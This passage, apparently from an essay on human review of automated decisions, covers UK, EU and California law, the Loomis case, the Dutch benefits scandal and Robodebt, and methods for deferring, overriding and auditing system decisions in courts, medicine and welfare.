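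Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version with looser rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change would remove an existing right for all decisions except those using "special category" data, such as data about health and ethnic origin.

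The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". At least on paper, this means a clerk who only presses a button to approve the computer's decision doesn't count. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a 2018 warning that officials often rubber-stamp such decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do more. The parallel British rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), apply the same test when a decision is reconsidered. Judging whether the reconsideration was meaningful must include how far its conclusion depends on profiling, so having an officer reread the same score may not be enough.

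British organisations still have limited guidance on what "meaningful" requires. *Data protection and privacy*, a part of the Act, lets a minister declare that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance until the end of May 2026. Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* gives that summer as the expected date for the final guidance and 2027 as the earliest for a statutory code, which courts must take into account. The ICO has already looked at how some employers recruit and found that they needed more consistent human involvement, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026).

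These laws can also give an organisation a reason to add a weak reviewer, because the special safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply once a person is meaningfully involved. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in British public bodies, notes that other laws will often still require human review and transparency. But if a council has an official read every file before a decision goes out, and a court accepts this as meaningful involvement, applicants lose the special right to contest the decision. They gain very little in return if the official catches few errors.

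### Checking a score against its own data

California's *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline employees. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

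National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so lawyers will probably dispute its meaning in court. But once someone shows that an employer used a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The law is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom thought its notice rules would burden businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

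A reviewer in California may corroborate a system's output with personnel files, witness interviews or the worker's own work, but may also use the data that produced the output, even though that data may be wrong. In a hypothetical warehouse, scanners often fail to register parcels in one aisle, so a system rates the man who works there as slow. His manager opens the scanner log, sees few parcels and confirms the rating, because the log contains the same error. She would have noticed the fault if she had counted the parcels on his trolley, but California's law does not require her to look beyond the log.

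### What a reviewer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act describes the reviewer's job in more detail for uses it classifies as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, deciding who gets welfare benefits and assisting courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

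Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it, since wrong advice misled the physicians in the first Pakistani trial despite their training. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator can inspect the override button and the training records, but these do not show whether anyone notices a wrong score.

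The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the reviewer's role in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its workings secret, and that a forecast based on group data denied him a sentence fitted to his own case.

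The court upheld the sentence, largely because the judge had been free to disagree with the score and had other reasons for the sentence. It also noted that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record for mistakes. But it ruled that judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include a warning to the judge about their limits, including that the scores describe groups, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some researchers had questioned whether it overstated the risk posed by minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the ruling in place.

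The warnings give judges good reasons for caution but no guidance on how to act on it. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overstate the risk of some defendants cannot tell from the warning whether a score of 8 out of 10 should be a 7 or a 4. She might ignore the warning or correct the score by too much, and the court required no evidence of how judges would respond.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

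The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise the official's freedom to disagree, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people cannot.

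His second criticism is that if reviewers don't catch a system's mistakes, requiring review makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. In *Loomis*, the judge's discretion helped answer the objections to COMPAS, although nobody had shown that judges could correct its errors. The requirement also lets the vendor and the agency blame the official who was supposed to stop a wrong score from leading to a wrong decision.

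The evidence that people can catch mistakes is somewhat better than Green's first criticism suggests, since the best mid-Atlantic bail judges and the call workers in Allegheny County did so. But an agency can usually comply with these laws without finding out whether its own reviewers help.

Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed human review works. It would then have to let the public examine and approve its case before adopting the system. Under this rule, Dane County would have needed evidence that the PSA ranked local defendants well and that the judge decided better with it. The trial there later gave little support for either claim.

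Officials might object that the rule requires testing only for the new system. While an agency gathers evidence, its staff keep deciding in the old way, which nobody has had to justify and which may be worse. A small trial with a control group would reduce this problem because it would also measure how well the old way works.

Contested labels are harder to deal with, because evidence about how well a tool or a judge predicts arrests won't satisfy somewho objects to using arrests as the measure. Public approval is the more useful half of Green's proposal in such cases, since people could object to the label before a court used the tool on anyone. A judge who sees the score later has to consider the same objection for each defendant, in a five-minute hearing.

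### What review rights can still do

People who defend a right to human review can accept much of Green's evidence, because the right has purposes besides accuracy. The right gives the affected person someone to ask. If the reviewer must record reasons, a lawyer can compare them with the facts. If the person can appeal, a court may find the agency's whole method unlawful, not just one decision.

Green's approval process can't replace review of individual cases. A legislature that examines a fraud-detection system in advance cannot foresee that a particular man's file will include someone else's debt. Someone has to hear his complaint after the error occurs. The law could therefore require an agency both to prove that its system works and to offer review.

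The value of the right to human review depends on what reviewers know and what they have the power to change. Two welfare scandals show how badly such review can fail.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The model behind the wrongful fraud accusations in the Netherlands chose which childcare benefit applications the tax office would check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. But they got no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not see whether citizenship was the only reason.

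The tax office also gave its officials little room to be lenient. It interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother receives €10,000 for the year and can't prove that she paid the last €200 of her share. It would be proportionate to ask for a small sum back, but under this interpretation she has to repay the full €10,000.

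Parents could formally object and go to court. Many waited a long time for an answer, and in some cases the tax office withheld relevant documents from them and from judges. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. Parents could therefore lose at every stage even with an official handling their case, a written decision and an appeal.

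The model was only one cause of the scandal. Fraud teams also pursued parents after investigating their childcare agencies, and the repayment rule would have ruined families no matter how the tax office selected them. To prevent the scandal, officials would have needed the power to ask for a proportionate repayment as well as better review of the scores.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used ordinary arithmetic to estimate how much people on benefits had earned. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only an annual total. The welfare department divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

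A hypothetical student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She reports everything correctly. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The department would conclude that she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and would ask her to pay money back.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers could get wage records from an employer when the figures did not match. Under the scheme, the department left recipients to disprove the estimate, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't respond, the department used the average. The Guardian reported in January 2017 that a leaked memo told welfare office staff not to handle debt disputes in person and to send people to the online system instead. People had trouble reaching a human, and the staff they did reach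 could not settle the dispute.

Independent review found the flaw in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its rulings, and continued to use averaging. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The following year it announced refunds of A$721 million.

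The scandal gives some support to both Green and his opponents. Officials could have checked the demands sent to thousands of people but did not, as Green would predict. But a tribunal member and a court, reviewing individual cases, established that the method was unlawful, as defenders of appeal rights would hope. The concession in court came 32 months after Carney's first decision. The scheme could have ended much sooner if a rule had required the agency to publish such decisions and, after losing, either appeal or change its method.

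### The right to correct the data

Someone with a false Robodebt needed the department to replace their average income with their actual earnings. A second official reviewing the same average would not have helped. The right to a human reviewer is therefore different from the right to correct the data, and a person may have one without the other.

EU law provides for both human intervention and the correction of inaccurate data. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not a computer made a decision about them. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU listed correcting inaccuracies separately from human intervention among the safeguards that a national law on automated decisions must include. OQ, who brought the case, had first asked for the removal of data she thought was wrong.

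People can only dispute data they can see. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. If the company claims this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. SCHUFA's refusal in OQ's case would be harder to defend under this ruling.

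California's law is much weaker here. A worker can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data if the employer relied primarily on a system to fire them, but has no right to correct the data or appeal the decision. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces earlier drafts that would have let workers get a copy of the most recent 12 months of data used in the decision and, at one stage, sue for damages themselves. A fired warehouse worker may now learn that his scanner rate was low without getting the log that would show the scanner was broken.

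The table compares what each right can do in three constructed disputes with a court or lender.

| Problem | What a reviewer can do | What a correction can do |
|---|---|---|
| The file contains another person's unpaid debt | Ignore it, if she notices | Remove it from this decision and later ones |
| A defendant missed a hearing because her child was in hospital | Take the excuse into account | Nothing, because she did miss the hearing |
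| A score uses arrests to stand in for crimes | Give the score less weight, without knowing how much less | Nothing, because the arrests did happen |

The first problem mainly requires a correction and then a new decision. The second requires a reviewer with the authority to make an exception. Neither right helps much with the third, because the training records are mostly about other people, and many are accurate records of arrests.

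The AI Act comes closest to addressing that dispute. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to state what they assume the training data measures and represents, and to examine the data for bias. This is one of the duties that legislators postponed to 2027 and 2028. Once it applies, the developer of a tool that predicts crime from arrests will have to acknowledge in its documentation that arrests are standing in for crime, and a regulator can question that choice. A defendant who thinks the label is wrong still won't have a right to make the developer change it.

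## Ways to divide decisions between system and person

These laws leave much of the design to the organisation. It can choose which cases the system decides, what reviewers see before they decide, when they may override the system and how to check the results. These choices affect who is harmed by wrong decisions.

### Passing cases to a person

Under deferral, the system should pass a case to a person when

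expected cost of the system's errors > expected cost of the reviewer's errors + cost of the review.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the first version of this rule, in 1970. Chow assumed that passing on a case carries a fixed penalty, whoever receives it. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should decide only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

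But reviewers are better at some cases than at others. In 2018 Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which developers take the reviewer's own decisions into account when they train the system. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train two functions together, one to predict the outcome and one to choose whether the system or the person should decide. If review is free and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to pass a case on whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the system to be right. Suppose a system's reading of a chest X-ray has an 80 percent chance of being right. Chow's rule with a 90 percent threshold would send the image to a radiologist. But if radiologists are right about only 75 percent of such images, the system should decide.

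Training the two functions together also helps when the model is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of an expert who is always right about the larger of two groups. A simple model fitted to everyone may do badly on both groups, but if the expert takes the larger group, developers can fit the model to the smaller one.

These ways of dividing decisions all require knowing how often the system and the reviewer are wrong. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that theoretical work on deferral generally assumes developers have the labels and costs they need. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes learning from people's past decisions and their results. But people often used information that is missing from the records. When they did, the records alone generally can't show how likely they were to choose each option,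 according to *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023).

Contested labels cause a further problem because a system's confidence applies only to the label it predicts. In a district where the police solve few crimes, a system might predict with 95 percent confidence that a man will not be arrested again. It would then decide his case itself instead of passing it to a person, even if it was wrong about whether he would commit another crime. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule, which applies one confidence threshold to every class, is not optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Developers would still need some correctly labelled cases to set those thresholds.

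The system may also never get feedback on its mistakes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that gets feedback from human experts only on the cases it passes to them. When such a system is confident but wrong, no expert sees the case. The person whose case it was suffers the consequences of the error, while the organisation saves the cost of a review.

Deferral can even make reviewers less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2 percent of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When the methods passed about 10 percent of all images to reviewers, they passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the rarer-class images. Reviewers therefore see a very different mix of cases from the one on which their accuracy was measured.

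The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a system had deferred. People who saw mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced mix. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt their correct answers. The participants were not experts, and radiologists may not expect an even mix. Still, a hospital should measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases specifically.

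### Triage in breast screening

In MASAI, the large Swedish mammography trial discussed earlier, AI decided only whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

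Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, while the reading workload fell by 44 percent. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found that the extra detection did not come with more false alarms, as 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups. Slightly fewer cancers emerged between screenings in the AI group, but the results are also compatible with a rate up to 18 percent higher with AI, just within the researchers' preset limit of 20 percent.

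The AI group got both triage and the software's help with detection, so the trial can't separate their effects. But it is good evidence for the combination, partly because the label is comparatively reliable. Cancers that screening misses are often diagnosed later, so the researchers could count many of the misses. Bail courts have no such way to discover unsolved crimes.

Even this label can be disputed, because screening can find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that finding the extra cancers was probably a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a tumour's size at detection doesn't show how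 it would have developed if left alone.

The risk of triage falls on women whose cancers get a low score, because they lose the second reader. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45 percent of the cancers that emerged between screenings. The other 55 percent would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. Losing the second reader may matter less than this suggests, because screening had already missed all of these cancers.

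When the labels in its training data are well established, a system can sometimes decide without a human reader. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking its results. It detected 87.2 percent of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. Its errors would harm the patients whose disease it missed, so a clinic would need to invite everyone it cleared back for regular tests.

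### An example with two labels

When people dispute the label, the deferral rule can produce opposite results for the same system. In a hypothetical example, a court tests a system and its judges on 1,000 past defendants, all released before trial. One side wants to predict any new arrest (label A), and the other only a new arrest that leads to a conviction for an offence with a victim (label B). The table counts wrong predictions under each label, using the same predictions throughout.

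| Charge | Cases | System, label A | Judges, label A | System, label B | Judges, label B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 400 | 40 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Assault | 350 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Drugs | 250 | 50 | 80 | 110 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 200 | 240 | 180 |

If the court must handle all cases the same way, the system is the better choice under label A, where it makes 50 fewer errors than the judges. Under label B, the judges make 60 fewer errors than the system, and they are the better choice if the burden of a review is less than 6 percent of the harm from an error. More data of the same kind would make these counts more precise but would not show which label to use.

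The court can do better by looking at each type of charge separately. Under both labels, the system does better than the judges on property charges and worse on assault charges. Only for drug charges does the better choice depend on which label is used. This suggests a cautious rule that the system should replace people only for kinds of cases where it does better under every defensible label.

Under this rule, the system would decide the property cases and the judges would decide the rest. That gives 170 errors under label A and 160 under label B, fewer than the judges make alone under either label. If label A is right, though, the judges would make 30 avoidable errors in the drug cases. Some of those errors would harm defendants, and others would lead to released defendants harming people.

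The cautious rule is inferred from this arithmetic, and no trial supports it. Rambachan's estimates for New York favoured a limited rule over full automation, which supports similar caution about missing outcomes.

A court would still have to decide which labels are defensible. An opponent could block the system by proposing a label that nobody would otherwise use, and a vendor could leave out the label on which its product does badly. Agreeing on the list of labels before anyone sees the results would make both tactics harder. For the patients in Schoeffer and colleagues' study of cardiac arrest, a hospital whose list included all ten ways of handling the unknown outcomes would leave far more cases to its doctors than one whose list included only two.

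The rule also treats the existing human decision as the safe choice, which is reasonable when people already decide tolerably well. But if judges jail many people needlessly, as Slobogin believes, leaving every disputed case to them protects a bad practice. A legislature could instead make release the default in disputed cases, and let a judge or a system depart from it only when the evidence supports doing so under every defensible label.

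### What the reviewer sees first

An organisation that leaves decisions to a human reviewer can choose when the reviewer sees the system's advice. People defer more when they see the advice before forming their own view, as the skin-condition study found. One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the advice.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading. However, the hospital still needs two radiologists for every examination, so the method doesn't save work the way MASAI did.

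A bail judge could similarly write down a provisional decision, look at the score and then make a final one. The court would learn how often the score changed her mind and in which direction. Defendants would wait longer for their hearings, since a one-minute step adds a fifth to a five-minute hearing. Deciding first also would not help with mistakes in police records that both she and the system use.

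The same caution applies to cases a system defers to a person. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which showing people the system's prediction on these cases pulled their answers towards it. That prediction may be of little use to them, because the system defers cases on which it is estimated to do worse than the person.

Another remedy is to make the reviewer pause before accepting the advice. Rastogi and colleagues found in a 2022 laboratory study that people under time pressure anchored strongly on the displayed answer, so more time might help. But Sánchez reports that training doctors to avoid biases has had inconsistent benefits, and that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do. A pause may help a doctor notice a symptom she overlooked, but it won't give a judge missing information, such as how many crimes the police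 failed to solve.

A system can also display how uncertain it is. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment, which tested whether arbitrary differences between models affect decisions in American college admissions. The experiment used two models that were about equally accurate at predicting whether a selective university would admit an applicant. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

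Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers say their data rule out effects larger than about one point. A one-point effect would still be considerable, because the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants.

The officers never saw both scores or any measure of uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether displaying uncertainty helps. It also cannot show why the scores mattered so little. The officers may have ignored the scores, in which case displaying uncertainty would be pointless, or they may have used them but disregarded small differences, in which case it would be mostly unnecessary. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide for directing their attention. A judge with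 a police report and an explicit recommendation might respond differently.

Most measures of uncertainty also leave out the dispute over the label. An estimate of "25 to 35 percent" for the risk of arrest may be accurate and still not account for unrecorded crime. For contested data, a more useful display would show predictions for two labels side by side. A judge who saw a 40 percent chance of any arrest and a 6 percent chance of a conviction for violence would know that the choice of label mattered in this case. She would then have to decide which risk justified detention, unless the law already specified it.

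### When a person may override

The simplest rule lets a reviewer override the system whenever she likes. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool, under this rule. All of them found some value in the PSA but tended to treat it as one tool among many. One judge said he would override it if a defendant had known mental health problems or faced a weapons charge. Others wanted to hear from the victim in domestic violence cases before accepting a recommendation.

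Some of the judges' reasons concerned the data. One judge noted that police stop and charge men of colour more often for minor drug offences, which gives them more convictions for the tool to count. If judges can override the tool freely, she can act on this, but a less careful judge can act on a stereotype. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm. Overly strict decisions harm defendants, and overly lenient ones harm victims.

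A court can instead require judges to give written reasons for overriding a score. Defendants can then challenge those reasons, which may also reveal faults in the system. If twenty judges reject scores because of old drug convictions, the developers have good grounds to examine that item. But requiring reasons does not guarantee fair overrides. Lee and colleagues cite Albright on Kentucky, where judges had to explain departures from the default. Albright found that they set harsher conditions than the default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

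To avoid discouraging overrides, a court could also ask judges for reasons in a random sample of the cases where they agree with the system. This would mean more work for judges, but it would reduce the risk to defendants that a judge accepts a wrong score to save time.

A third option is to limit the number of overrides. Suppose eight of a manager's ten most confident overrides are right, but only eight of her next twenty are. Each right override corrects an error and each wrong one creates one, so the first ten prevent six errors on balance and the next twenty add four. A limit of ten would make her save her overrides for the clearest cases. This idea has some indirect support from the finding that managers who overrode hiring tests often ended up with worse hires.

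A limit on overrides works badly when the label is systematically wrong. If a score overstates the risk of 150 out of 1,000 defendants because police patrol their district heavily, a judge with 50 overrides can correct at most a third of those cases. A limit meant to stop careless exceptions then leaves at least 100 defendants with overstated scores uncorrected. When many reviewers reach their limit for the same reason, the court should first check whether the system is at fault.

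Finally, a court could let judges override a score only to be more lenient, so that a judge may release someone with a high score but may not jail someone with a low one. The PSA's guidelines have changed partly in this direction. DeMichele and colleagues explain that an older framework could recommend detention and its replacement cannot, although judges can still order it.

This rule suits people who worry mainly that judges detain defendants because they fear blame. Under it, errors harm defendants less and possible victims more, so a legislature might make exceptions for specific evidence of danger, such as a threat. The rule also lets judges correct for contested data in only one direction. If a tool underestimates the risk of some violent offenders because police solve few assaults in their city, a judge who knows this cannot act on it.

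In child protection, it isn't clear which decision is lenient, because leaving a child at home is lenient towards the parents but may endanger the child. An agency that wanted a one-way rule would first have to decide whether to protect the parents or the child from its mistakes.

### Testing the arrangement in use

An organisation can't rely on reviewers to report a failing system. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. The organisation therefore needs checks that don't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem.

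One check is to audit a random sample of the cases the system decided alone. If the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, an audit of 300 has only about a 5 percent chance of finding no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean audit is therefore good evidence that the overall error rate is below 1 percent. It is much weaker evidence about small groups. If 20 of the 300 cases come from one district where the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the audit has a 12 percent chance of finding no errors there.

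Auditors also need evidence from outside the disputed record. A child protection agency could visit a random sample of families whose reports it dismissed because of low scores. The visits would show what was happening in homes the agency normally never sees, which would reduce the problem of selective labels. But these families would face an intrusive visit so that the agency could protect others from its mistakes.

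A second check is to keep making some decisions without the score. A court could continue Dane County's comparison by withholding the score in a small random share of cases, to find out whether the advice still changed decisions years later. Judges would also keep some practice in deciding unaided. If the score helps, people whose cases are decided without it get worse decisions, so the court should keep that group as small as the comparison allows.

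Such a comparison is still partly useful when people dispute the label. It can show that the score leads judges to jail more people, or to treat two groups more differently, without assuming who would have committed a crime. But the court has to choose an outcome to judge the decisions by before it can say they got better.

An organisation can also test whether its reviewers know anything the system doesn't. In 2023, Alur and colleagues proposed a method that compares people with the same or nearly the same recorded facts for whom a reviewer made different predictions. Suppose a court finds 100 pairs of defendants with matching files. In each pair, a judge expected one to miss court and the other to appear, and exactly one did miss court. If she had only the recorded facts and random hunches, she would be right in 50 pairs on average. If she is right in 65, luck is an unlikely explanation,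 because it would produce a result that good less than once in 500 tries.

Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors seemed to use information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. Passing the test shows that the doctors have something to add, but doesn't prove that they should decide. The hospital might record the extra information and include it in the score, or let doctors override the score in a limited set of cases.

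Schechtman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that advisers at Georgia State University had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm in about two thirds of their interventions with students. This evidence is weaker because it shows that advisers had other reasons to act, but not that those reasons predicted who needed help.

The result of the test also depends on which outcome the court uses as the label. If the court uses arrests, a judge who recognises people likely to commit crimes that the police never solve would fail the test, while a judge who knows which streets the police patrol most might pass. Missed hearings are again the better outcome to start with, although the test can include only defendants whom judges released.

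Judges may welcome the results. The judges DeMichele and colleagues interviewed wanted local data on how accurate the tool and their own intuition were. One guessed that judges were right half the time, the tool 60 percent of the time and the two together 80 percent, but the study did not measure any of these figures. DeMichele and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly report results to judges, which would give them some of the feedback that courts normally lack.

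These checks protect no one if the organisation keeps using a system that fails them. Robodebt, for example, continued long after a tribunal member had rejected its method. Before using a system, an agency can publish the findings that would lead it to suspend the system, name someone outside the project with the power to suspend it, and say how staff will make decisions while it is suspended.

The agency also has to keep the facts and scores behind each decision so that it can correct past errors. Suppose it finds that a label was wrong, recalculates 10,000 old scores, and learns that 600 decisions would have been different. Of those 600 people, 400 should have received help but did not, and 200 received help they would not have received under the corrected scores. The agency can reopen the 400 cases and leave the other 200 decisions unchanged. It then bears the cost of its own mistakes,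 including payments it would not have made with a better label.
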